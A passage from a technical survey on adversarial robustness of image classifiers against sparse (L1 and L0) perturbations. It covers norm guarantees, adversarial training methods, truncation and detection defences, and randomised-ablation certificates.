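For a linear classifier, the guarantee is almost three times as large. With m for the margin and w for the weights, the dual-norm rule gives two limits. The L1 guarantee means that the largest absolute weight is at most m/ε₁, and the L-infinity guarantee means that the absolute weights add up to at most m/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights cannot exceed the product of these two quantities, so

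‖w‖₂ ≤ m / √(ε₁ · ε∞)

An L2 attacker needs a perturbation of size m/‖w‖₂ to bring the margin to zero, which is at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61. This covers the usual L2 budget. Croce and Hein's general formula for any p above 1 is

guaranteed Lp size = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The formula applies when neither budget's allowed set contains the other's. The linear guarantee does not depend on the number of inputs, but the weaker guarantee shrinks as that number grows.

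Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and act as a different linear classifier in each. To use the formula on such a network, Croce and Hein take the distance from the image to the edge of its region or to the decision boundary, whichever is smaller. They do this in both L1 and L-infinity, then put the two distances into the formula in place of the budgets. A small region therefore gives a small guarantee. They later acknowledged that their method of training networks for such guarantees works only for small networks and fairly small budgets.

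They conjectured that the linear result would hold approximately for larger networks, and an experiment in their 2021 paper supports this. They briefly retrained the L-infinity network from the start of this section using only L1 and L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, about the same as the 67.0% to 68.4% from four methods that also trained on L2 attacks. These accuracies were measured by running attacks, so they don't certify that the network is robust.

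The formula does not cover L0, so any protection against sparse changes has to come from the L1 guarantee itself.

### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

L-infinity-trained networks may do badly under L1 attacks because those attacks can make a few large changes that an L-infinity budget forbids. In the capped experiments introduced earlier, Shirian and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much L1 attacks depend on this freedom. They used an L1 budget of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, with caps ranging from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each of the 18 pairings of an attack (L1-APGD, SLIDE or FMN) with one of six undefended networks, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

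A cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each value was enough in every setting. On one CIFAR-100 network, L1-APGD and FMN needed changes of only 2/255. At that cap, an attacker must change at least 510 values to use a full L1 budget of 4. Undefended networks therefore fail under L1 attacks even when the attacker cannot make large changes to any single value.

The capped attacks spread their changes more widely than the uncapped ones, even after accounting for their smaller use of the budget. Shirian and colleagues took the images that a capped attack had broken and reran the uncapped attack on them with the same total change. With L1-APGD on a CIFAR-10 network, the median largest change was 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it. On an ImageNet network, it was 0.46 without the cap and 0.02 with it.

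Clipping a finished perturbation can lower an attack's success rate even more than in the earlier example. FMN succeeded on 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images when it searched under a cap of 16/255, but on only 3.8% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its uncapped perturbations to the same limit. Clipping removes part of the perturbation, and the attack cannot use the freed budget elsewhere.

At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The uncapped results were sometimes too low, however, as on the ImageNet vision transformer discussed earlier. On 700 images and another ImageNet network, one run of L1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the figures were 92.4% and 94.4%. SLIDE's results are also harder to interpret because only its capped version used the exact projection, and this better projection could have hidden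 part of the cap's effect.

Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. The table gives the tightest cap that kept 95% of the uncapped success.

| Network | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on several norms | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 transformer, trained on L-infinity | none | 64/255 |
| ImageNet transformer, trained on L-infinity | none | 4/255 |

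L1-APGD should need large changes on the L-infinity-trained transformers, because any perturbation capped at 8/255 is also allowed under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An image that withstands every L-infinity attack at that budget therefore also withstands the capped L1 attack, whatever the L1 budget. SLIDE's result on ImageNet does not fit this explanation well.

The figures for the L1-trained network are based on few successful attacks. At a budget of 4, L1-APGD fooled the network on 8.7% of images without a cap and 8.4% with a cap of 32/255.

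### How the norm and the algorithm shape a perturbation

Duhme and colleagues approached concentration from another direction in February 2026, by varying p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine kinds of network, both convolutional networks and transformers, on four image collections. One of their measures of concentration, the Hoyer measure, is closely related to the effective number of changed values that Shirian and colleagues used:

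effective number E = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

Hoyer measure = (√n − √E) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of values in the image. If only one value changes, E and the Hoyer measure are both 1. If every value changes by the same amount, E is n and the Hoyer measure is 0. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with equal totals, the median E was 37 without a cap and 90 with one, which corresponds to Hoyer measures of about 0.91 and 0.84.

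Duhme and colleagues also measured smoothness, for example by how little a perturbation changes when blurred. Smoothness increased with p until about 1.4 and then levelled off, while concentration peaked near 1.3. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5, near the lower end for convolutional networks and often near the upper end for transformers. Because they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, the averaged curves show where a peak lies but not how large the original differences were.

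The switch from L1-APGD at p = 1 to a method that works only above 1 probably explains the peak near 1.3. On most networks, the second method changed fewer pixels at p = 1.01 than L1-APGD did at p = 1, although the two norms are nearly identical. An attack's norm therefore does not determine how concentrated its perturbations are, and an evaluator who makes claims about sparsity should measure it on the attacked images.

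### Reporting a robustness profile

A profile lists one network's robust accuracy under several norms, with the perturbation budget for each. Here are the profiles of the CIFAR-10 network from the start of this section, before and after Croce and Hein retrained it on L1 and L-infinity attacks.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | Average of the three | Robust to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
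| Before | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| After | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 53.7% | 42.2% |

Scores in the same column are comparable because both networks faced the same attacks with the same budget. Retraining lowered the L-infinity score by 3.8 points and raised the L1 score by 41. Comparing scores along a row doesn't tell us which norm a network resists better, because the result depends on the budget chosen for each norm. The original network scored 59.8% against L2 attacks and 48.1% against L-infinity attacks, but a larger L2 budget could reverse that order.

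Reference networks make figures in different norms easier to interpret. An evaluator can place each score on a scale from an undefended network to a specialist, meaning a network trained against that norm:

carry-over = (score − undefended score) / (specialist's score − undefended score)

In the MNIST table, carry-over is 84% from L2 training to L1, 67% from L1 training to L2, and about zero from L-infinity training to L1. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results, it is 75% from L1 to L-infinity but 25% from L-infinity to L1. These percentages depend on the budgets and on how good the specialist is, so the evaluator should calculate them at several budgets. It also helps to use networks with the same architecture and training data, and to report their clean accuracies.

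The average can hide a complete failure in one norm. The L2-trained MNIST network averages 46.7% over the three norms, yet only 0.4% of images survive all three attacks. The last column of a profile, the share of images that survive every attack, is more informative for security, but the evaluator has to compute it image by image. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network with scores of 65.7% and 62.5% had a clean accuracy of 91.2%. From these figures alone, the share of images robust to both norms could have been anywhere from 37.0% to 62.5%. It was 61.1%, so nearly all the images that survived one attack also survived the other.

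Robustness to each attack separately does not guarantee robustness to a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split each perturbation between L1 and L-infinity changes, with both budgets scaled down to match, that network's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. They also showed that, on some artificial data, a non-linear classifier can resist attacks in each norm separately, but no classifier can resist the mixtures.

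Some budgets allow a direct check across norms. An L1 budget of 12 includes every change to twelve colour values or to four whole pixels, so true robust accuracy at that L1 budget cannot be higher than at either of those L0 budgets. If measured accuracy on the same images is higher under L1 than under L0, the L1 attack has missed perturbations that the L0 attack found, and the evaluator should add those to the L1 result before comparing networks.

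## Training and detection as defences against sparse perturbations

A network usually resists attacks under a given norm best when it has been trained on attacks under that norm, but this training is harder for L1 and L0 than for L-infinity. Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images, so a 20-step attack makes each update take about 21 times the computation of ordinary training. Developers therefore use only 10 or 20 steps, while each attack in sparse-AutoAttack runs for up to 10,000 steps.

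Attacks with only a few steps work fairly well under L-infinity because the best step moves every value by the full budget, so the gradient is needed only for the direction of each change. Under L1 and L0, the attack must also choose which values to change, and it has few steps in which to correct a bad choice. A network trained against such an attack may then learn to resist only the kind of perturbation that the attack tends to find.

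### Catastrophic overfitting in L1 training

Catastrophic overfitting occurs when a network becomes robust to the attack used in training but fails against stronger ones. Under L-infinity, it mainly affects fast methods that take a single gradient step, but under L1 it also happens with ten steps. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, try to prevent it under L-infinity by changing only the norm of the training attack.

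Croce and Hein cite a CIFAR-10 network that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained with standard L1 PGD in 2020. Its gradients were badly masked, and its robust accuracy was below 8% at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein saw a similar collapse when they trained a network with ten steps of SLIDE, changing 1% of the values per step. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and 100 iterations of L1-APGD. After about 4,000 training updates, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, but its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high, so testing with SLIDE alone would not have revealed the failure.

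They hypothesise that the collapse happens because standard L1 PGD always produces perturbations of about the same sparsity, so the network is never trained on the other perturbations the budget allows. But in one of their own experiments, changing a fixed 5% of the values per step prevented the collapse, although the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Constant sparsity therefore can't be the whole cause, and steps that are too sparse may matter more.

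Training with L1-APGD, which adjusts the sparsity of its steps to each image, avoided the collapse. Croce and Hein used ten steps, starting with changes to 5% of the values, and left out the larger starting budgets they use for testing. The resulting network is the L1-trained one in their 2021 comparison, and it had 60.3% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack.

### A cheaper method for L1

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, trace the problem to how these attacks take steps. Changing only the values with the largest gradients strongly favours sparse perturbations, so a network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser ones, which the L1 budget also allows.

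Their method, Fast-EG-L1, takes one step along the full gradient and then projects the result onto the L1 ball:

new perturbation = projection of (δ + α · gradient / ‖gradient‖₂)

Suppose Fast-EG-L1 starts from a perturbation of zero, with a gradient of (0.9, −0.5, 0.1, 0.05), a step size α of 1 and a budget of 1.2. The step is (0.87, −0.48, 0.10, 0.05), and the projection reduces it to (0.79, −0.40, 0.01, 0). A SLIDE step of the same total size, set to change two values, would be (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0). The number of values that Fast-EG-L1 changes depends on the gradient rather than a setting.

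The table compares the method with others on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12. FGSM-RS and N-FGSM are one-step methods that add random noise before the step, and NuAT also penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 hours |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.3% | 0.67 hours |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 hours |
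| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 hours |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 hours |

Fast-EG-L1 takes about a quarter as long as L1-APGD and scores 5.5 points lower. The L1-APGD result is below the 60.3% that Croce and Hein's network achieves, so other training settings matter too.

Jiang and colleagues got their best result with a training budget of 24, twice the test budget. Robust accuracy was 50.3% and clean accuracy 76.1%, compared with 38.2% and 69.7% for a training budget of 12, and 48.1% and 70.1% for 36.

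### Training against L0 attacks

Zhong and Liu trained networks on 20 steps of sparse PGD, which updates the positions and colours of a perturbation separately. For each batch, they chose at random between the attack's projected and unprojected versions. They also let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing, and restarted it from random scores only after its set of pixels had stayed the same for ten steps, instead of three. Frequent restarts help a long attack to explore, but they waste much of a 20-step one.

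They used sparse PGD in two kinds of training. The first, sAT, is ordinary adversarial training. The second, sTRADES, uses the loss from an existing method called TRADES:

loss = error on the clean image + β · difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack. The constant β sets the balance between them.

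The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20 pixels. The third column shows each network's accuracy against the kind of attack it had trained on. For sparse PGD, which has two versions, the column gives the lower accuracy.

| Training | Clean images | Attack used in training | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 2.4% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 4.5% |
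| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

sTRADES gives up only about four points of clean accuracy compared with an undefended network's 93.9%. But all four networks look much better under their own training attack than under the combined test. The gap is 20 points even for sTRADES.

### Why fast L0 training is unstable

Using a single step of sparse PGD would save most of the training time, but it makes the trained models much less robust. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, report that cutting the number of steps from 20 to one lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

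To find the cause, they first tested whether the one-step attack had chosen the right pixels but changed them by the wrong amount, as happens in L-infinity training. They scaled the attack's perturbations to between 20% and 100% of their full size. A network trained with a budget of 20 pixels kept at least 69.1% accuracy on these images. Its accuracy was higher on the full-size perturbations (90.4%) than on clean images (77.5%), but sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

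The one-step attack chose the wrong pixels to perturb. In a separate comparison, on networks trained with 20-step sAT, its pixels were almost entirely different from those chosen by sparse-AutoAttack. This explains why seven of eight remedies borrowed from other norms left robust accuracy at 14.1% or less. The exception was NuAT, at 51.9%.

A larger training budget makes the attack more likely to include some of the right pixels, but it also makes training less stable. With a budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT had only 32.5% clean accuracy and still had zero robust accuracy. Clean accuracy swung widely throughout training.

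Zhong and colleagues explain the instability with a bound on how much the training gradient can change between two settings of the network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

change in gradient ≤ a · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + b · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4c

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the two settings, and a, b and c describe how smoothly the network's scores vary. If the parameters barely change, the first term is close to zero, but the second may not be, because the worst perturbation can shift abruptly to a different set of pixels.

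The possible jump is largest under L0. With the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, two allowed perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in L2 distance for L0 (120 pixels), 6.9 for L1 (24), 3.5 for L-infinity (8/255) and 1 for L2 (0.5). These are upper limits, so actual jumps may be smaller, but measurements support the explanation. Slightly shifting a trained network's parameters made the loss vary by tens of units for L0, even with a training budget of one pixel, but by only about 0.1 for L-infinity.

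Their remedy is to smooth the loss by combining the TRADES loss with soft labels, which replace a target of 100% for the correct class with a less certain one based on the network's earlier predictions. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the improved one-step method reached 63.0% robust accuracy and 82.5% clean accuracy after 50 minutes of training. The best 20-step network reached 65.5% robust accuracy after 5 hours and 22 minutes. The one-step network's clean accuracy is seven points below that of the original sTRADES network.

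### Training for several norms at once

A network can also train on attacks in several norms. The simplest method averages the losses from all of them. In 2020, Maini and colleagues introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which builds a single perturbation by trying a step in each norm at every iteration and keeping the step that raises the loss most. The table compares their networks with one trained only on L1 attacks. All three have the same basic architecture, and the L1 budget is 12.

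| Training | Clean images | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only, with L1-APGD | 87.1% | 60.3% |
| Three norms, average loss | 84.6% | 46.8% |
| Three norms, MSD | 82.1% | 46.5% |

The 14-point gap in L1 accuracy probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained against several norms. Part of the gap may arise because Maini and colleagues trained with an older and weaker L1 attack. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment with smaller budgets, training on both L1 and L-infinity lowered accuracy by only four or five points in each norm.

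Training on only the two extreme norms, L1 and L-infinity, takes less compute than also training on the norms between them, and can work about as well. Croce and Hein briefly retrained a network this way after it had been trained against L-infinity attacks, and it gained most of its L1 robustness from the retraining.

Newer methods mostly try to raise the share of images still classified correctly under every attack, often called union accuracy. *S2O* extends a multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh with a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports record union accuracy for two sets of perturbation budgets. One has an L-infinity budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. The other has the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 but an L2 budget of 1.5, three times the usual size.

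*Robust CurveMoE* combines several networks, called experts, taken from a path of well-performing parameter settings between trained networks. Another component weights the experts for each image. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8%. Even with this gain, more than four fifths of the CIFAR-100 images still fail under at least one attack.

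Adding more kinds of attack to training doesn't always improve robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network and measures how training on each of several attacks affects robustness to the others. The effects added up to a small net loss of robustness. Training on the pixel attack reduced robustness to that same attack, perhaps because the starting parameters were poorly suited to it.

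Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy "union", but this average can be much higher than the share of images that survive both attacks. *Auto-ART* found that ten public models scored an average of 23.5 points lower in their worst norm than in L-infinity. The true gap is probably larger, since *Auto-ART*'s only L1 attack was EAD. High union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity is also weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can change 20 pixels.

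### Dropping the largest terms

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) modify the network's first layer. A neuron in this layer normally multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In their truncated version, it drops the k largest and k smallest products and adds up the rest.

Suppose k = 1 and the products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The ordinary sum is 1.1 and the truncated sum is 0.9. If an attacker changes one input so that the first product becomes −10, the ordinary sum falls to −9.4. The truncated sum falls only to 0.2, because the neuron drops the smallest product, −10, and the largest, 0.4.

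This is the worst an attacker can do with one change. In general, k changes cannot push the truncated sum below the sum of the smallest d − 2k original products, where d is the number of inputs. The protection can disappear once the attacker makes more than k changes. If the second product also becomes −10, the neuron drops only one of the two, and the sum falls to −10.1. With images, the box limits how extreme the products can become, so the failure may be more gradual.

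The theory covers a simple case with two equally common labels, in which each input feature has Gaussian noise around a mean shifted slightly towards the correct label. No classifier stays accurate if an attacker can change too many features. For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean shift of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier has an error rate of about 16% without an attack. An attacker who can change about 920 features can force an error rate of at least 39% on any classifier.

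Beliaev and colleagues prove that the budget a truncated linear classifier with the best weights can tolerate grows with essentially the same power of d, the number of inputs, as the best possible budget. In the example, that power is one half. The result ignores factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, so at realistic sizes the best possible classifier could tolerate several times as many changes as the truncated one.

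This defence is harder to apply to photographs for two reasons. Each pixel has three colour values, which the neuron sorts separately, so protecting against 20 changed pixels requires k = 60. Most image networks also begin with small filters rather than neurons that take the whole image as input. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has only 27 products, and an attacker who changes five pixels in its window controls 15 of them. For such networks, Beliaev and colleagues had to use a heuristic extension that the theorem does not cover.

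One defence combined truncation with training on adversarial examples from Sparse-RS, which were refreshed at intervals. In the reported experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, adversarial training alone failed against L0 attacks, while the combination performed strongly and needed little computation. The combination also reportedly had an advantage over randomised ablation when changed values may leave the normal range, but this matters little for images, whose values must stay within that range.

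The evidence from the truncation study is limited because it used Sparse-RS for both training and testing. The other attack it tested, the Pointwise Attack, also works without gradients, and the study predates the gradient-based sparse PGD. Its finding that adversarial training alone fails has not held up, since sTRADES later achieved substantial L0 robustness without truncation.

### Detecting attacked inputs

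A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise attacks as they arrive. *USAD* examines groups of queries instead of single images. It compares the classifier's internal features for a recent group with those for a reference set of clean images, using two measures:

- how widely the features are spread
- how the features vary when the detector adds random noise to each image

To set the alarm threshold, the detector pools both sets of images, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the combined measure for each split. If only 5% of these splits exceed the threshold, the detector raises a false alarm on about 5% of clean groups.

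Earlier detectors of this type needed large groups of queries. In one comparison, an older measure detected 91% of attacked groups of 100, but only 59% of attacked groups of 20. *USAD* reports almost perfect detection with groups of ten against an attack whose perturbations are limited to 4/255, at least 24.8 points better than competing methods. It also tests groups in which as few as 20% of the queries are attacks.

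These main results are for L-infinity and L2 attacks. *USAD* also uses L1-APGD, but L1 perturbations can be dense, so detecting them would not show that the detector recognises changes to a few pixels. A sparse attack might disturb the features differently.

*USAD* tests an adaptive attack, one designed with the detector in mind, and reports that the detector remains robust. This is much stronger evidence than results from attacks that ignore the detector, but it doesn't establish whether the detector withstands sparse attacks, which need their own adaptive test. One such test could run Sparse-RS with a loss that combines the classifier's margin with a penalty for unusual features.

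Group testing also does not identify which image in a flagged group is the attack, and it may miss a single altered image sent among hundreds of normal ones. Harmless differences from the reference set, such as those caused by a new camera, could trigger a false alarm.

### Testing a defence before trusting its score

Each defence needs the full L1 or L0 evaluation described earlier, together with checks aimed at its particular weakness.

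| Defence | How its score could mislead | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| L1 training | The network resists only perturbations as sparse as those in training | Run SLIDE at several sparsity settings, plus a strong attack not used in training |
| L0 training | The network resists only the pixels that the training attack chooses | Run Sparse-RS and GRS with new random starts, and compare them with the training attack |
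| Training for several norms | An average or a weak L1 attack hides a failure | Count survivors image by image, then add a mixed-norm attack and an L0 attack |
| Truncation | Sorting hides useful gradients, or the test stops at budget k | Use gradients from a copy without truncation, and test budgets above k |
| Detection | The attacker ignores the detector | Attack the classifier and detector together, with sparse changes and small shares of attacked queries |

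During adversarial training, the developer should also regularly run a stronger attack on a few hundred held-out images. A sudden gap between the results of this attack and the training attack is the clearest sign of catastrophic overfitting. The final evaluation should use the exact network the developer intends to release, because robustness can collapse between one saved version and the next. Fast L0 training is unstable, so the developer should repeat it with several random seeds and report the spread of results.

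Evaluators of a detector should count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier without raising an alarm. They should report the attack success rate together with the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every input would stop every attack.

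## Certifying L0 robustness by randomised ablation

Unlike testing a defence with attacks, a certificate can rule out a stronger attack. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a way to obtain certificates for L0 budgets, even on images as large as ImageNet's. Randomised ablation builds a new classifier from a network's votes on mostly hidden copies of the image. The proof applies to this classifier rather than to the ordinary network, which is harder to verify.

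### How the vote works

For an image with d pixels, the method works as follows.

1. Choose k of the d pixel positions at random, with every set of k positions equally likely.
2. Keep those pixels and replace all the others with a special symbol that means "hidden".
3. Ask a network trained on such images for a label.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and answer with the most common label.

In their main MNIST tests, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of an image, so the network received less than 6% of the image at a time. An attacker can't know which pixels a given copy will keep. If the attacker changes only a few pixels, most copies include none of the changed ones.

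### Why a few pixels can move only a few votes

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the network answers with label i on a random copy of image x. If an attacker changes r pixels to produce image x′, then for every label i

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

Of the C(d, k) ways to choose the visible pixels, C(d − r, k) include no changed pixel, so Δ is the probability that a copy shows at least one.

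The bound follows from splitting pᵢ(x) into two parts. The first is the probability that the copy shows no changed pixel and the network outputs i. Without a changed pixel, x and x′ produce the same copy and the same output, so this part is equal for both images. The second is the probability that the copy shows a changed pixel and the network outputs i. This part is between 0 and Δ for either image, so pᵢ(x) and pᵢ(x′) differ by at most Δ.

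The proof holds for any network and any colours the attacker chooses. It also works in pixel L0, because the method hides or keeps all three colour values of a pixel together.

### From the bound to a certificate

Suppose that we have a lower bound p on the winning label's probability and an upper bound q on every other label's probability. Either of two conditions guarantees that the winning label stays the same after any r changes:

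majority condition: p − Δ > 1/2

runner-up condition: p − Δ > q + Δ

The majority condition requires the winner to keep more than half the votes, so no rival can pass it. The runner-up condition requires the winner to stay ahead even if it loses as many votes as possible and its closest rival gains as many as possible. If the winner has 70% of the votes and every rival has at most 10%, the majority condition tolerates a Δ of up to 0.20 and the runner-up condition a Δ of up to 0.30. On MNIST with k = 45, these limits correspond to three and six changed pixels.

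Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the majority condition. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, so the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. The runner-up condition needs bounds on all the labels at once, which makes each bound looser, especially when there are many labels.

Levine and Feizi's procedure uses 1,000 randomly ablated copies of an image to pick the label that is probably the most common, then 10,000 new copies to compute a lower bound on that label's probability with 95% confidence. The second batch has to be new because reusing the batch that selected the label would tend to overestimate its probability. The 95% applies to each image separately, so in a test of 1,000 images, up to 50 bounds could be wrong on average. Levine and Feizi also repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificates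 did not change.

The certificate covers the ideal vote over all possible copies. In use, the classifier estimates that vote from a fresh sample of copies, with a small chance of error, and abstains if the leading labels are too close. *Position* (2025), which warns that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, stresses that smoothing certifies the voting classifier. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys the network alone, perhaps to save time, has no guarantee.

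### What 45 visible pixels can certify

The table applies the majority condition to MNIST with k = 45.

| Changed pixels | Δ | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | over 55.7% |
| 4 | 0.211 | over 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.378 | over 87.8% |
| 11 | 0.480 | over 98.0% |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible |

With 10,000 copies, certifying eight pixels takes about 8,840 votes, slightly more than 87.8%, because the lower bound allows for sampling error. The method can certify at most 11 pixels, because at 12 more than half of the copies show a changed pixel and even a unanimous vote is not enough. The runner-up condition has the same limit, since it requires a lead of more than 2Δ, which at 12 pixels is more than 100% of the votes.

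Keeping fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the network less accurate. The ceilings in the next table follow from the formula, and the other figures are Levine and Feizi's MNIST results.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Highest possible certificate | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 26 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 11 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 70 | 98.2% | 7 pixels | 6 pixels |
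| 100 | 98.8% | 5 pixels | 4 pixels |

If each copy keeps only 20 pixels, the network misclassifies too many copies for the correct class to win by a large margin. If each copy keeps 100, the vote is nearly unanimous on many images, but an attacker who changes six pixels can alter more than half of the copies. The best k is between these values, and a developer has to find it by testing.

### Hidden pixels, training and cost

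The network must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as a pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce. Colour images get six channels instead of three. Filling hidden pixels with the average colour of the training set worked almost as well, probably because few real pixels have exactly that colour, so the network can still recognise the hidden ones. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7.

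Training requires little more than hiding pixels in each batch, using the same k as in the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network overfitted badly. With 75 visible pixels, it correctly labelled 99.3% of the ablated copies of training images but only 74.1% of those of test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi because the network never saw a complete training image and probably never saw the same ablated copy twice.

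Most of the cost comes later. Each certificate takes 11,000 forward passes with the original settings, and an ordinary prediction takes 10,000.

### The results of 2019

The table gives the setting with the best median certificate on each dataset. In the median, a misclassified image counts as having no certificate.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Ordinary network's accuracy | Accuracy with ablation | Median certificate |
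|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The ImageNet figure comes from 400 images, and the many misclassified ones lower it. Among the 61% of images with a certificate for the correct label, the median was 33 pixels. The formula allows at most 34 for k = 1,000, so the vote was almost unanimous on at least half of these images, and the method could have certified at most one more pixel on them without hiding more of the picture.

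Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack, which needed to change a median of 31 pixels. It had needed 9 against an undefended network and 22 against Binary ABS, the best earlier defence. The classifier's true median therefore lies between 8 and 31.

Both ends of this range are probably loose. The certificate must hold for every network that could have produced these votes, and it cannot exceed 11 at this setting. The attack result comes from only 275 images, and Sparse-RS might well succeed with fewer than 31 pixels, since it was much stronger than the Pointwise Attack on Binary ABS.

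### Why hiding pixels beats replacing them

At about the same time, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a different L0 certificate in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random, without marking which values it has replaced.

Their certificate compares how often the original and the attacked input produce each noisy copy. Suppose the inputs are zeros and ones, the method keeps each value with probability 0.8, and the attacker flips one value. The copies fall into two groups:

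- Copies that show the original value at the attacked position make up 80% of those from the original input and 20% of those from the attacked one.
- Copies that show the flipped value make up 20% and 80%.

In the worst case, as many of the correct label's votes as possible come from copies that the attack makes rarer. If the correct label has 90% of the votes, the first group supplies 80 points, which shrink to 20 under attack, and the second supplies the other 10, which grow to 40. The correct label still has 60%, so the prediction is safe against one change. By the same calculation, the correct label needs more than 87.5% of the votes to be safe. With more changes there are more groups, and the votes are assigned to them in order, starting with the group whose share the attack shrinks by the largest factor.

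This certificate is exact if nothing is known about the network, but real networks are usually better than the worst case. Lee and colleagues checked this on black-and-white MNIST images by trying every possible change to one or two pixels. The method certified 92.1% of images against one change and 77.4% against two, while the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%. They also tested molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, using decision trees simple enough that the worst attack could be computed exactly. For one changed feature, the general bound on the predicted probability was off by 0.358 on average.

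The main weakness of random replacement is that the network isn't given which values are real. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information this loses for images of ImageNet's size. They compared the two methods at settings where both need 59.6% of the votes to certify one changed colour value, which means replacement keeps 10% of the values and ablation keeps 9.6%. Yet a copy with hidden values carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, while a copy with replaced values carries only about 51,000. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which isn't true of real photographs, but the practical results agree with it. The median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels with replacement and 8 with ablation. On ImageNet it was one colour value with replacement and 16 whole pixels with ablation.

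Replacement on ImageNet also needed a calculation with very large integers. This took about four days for each combination of budget and noise level, but the results can be reused for any model on images of that size.

### What a tighter analysis gains

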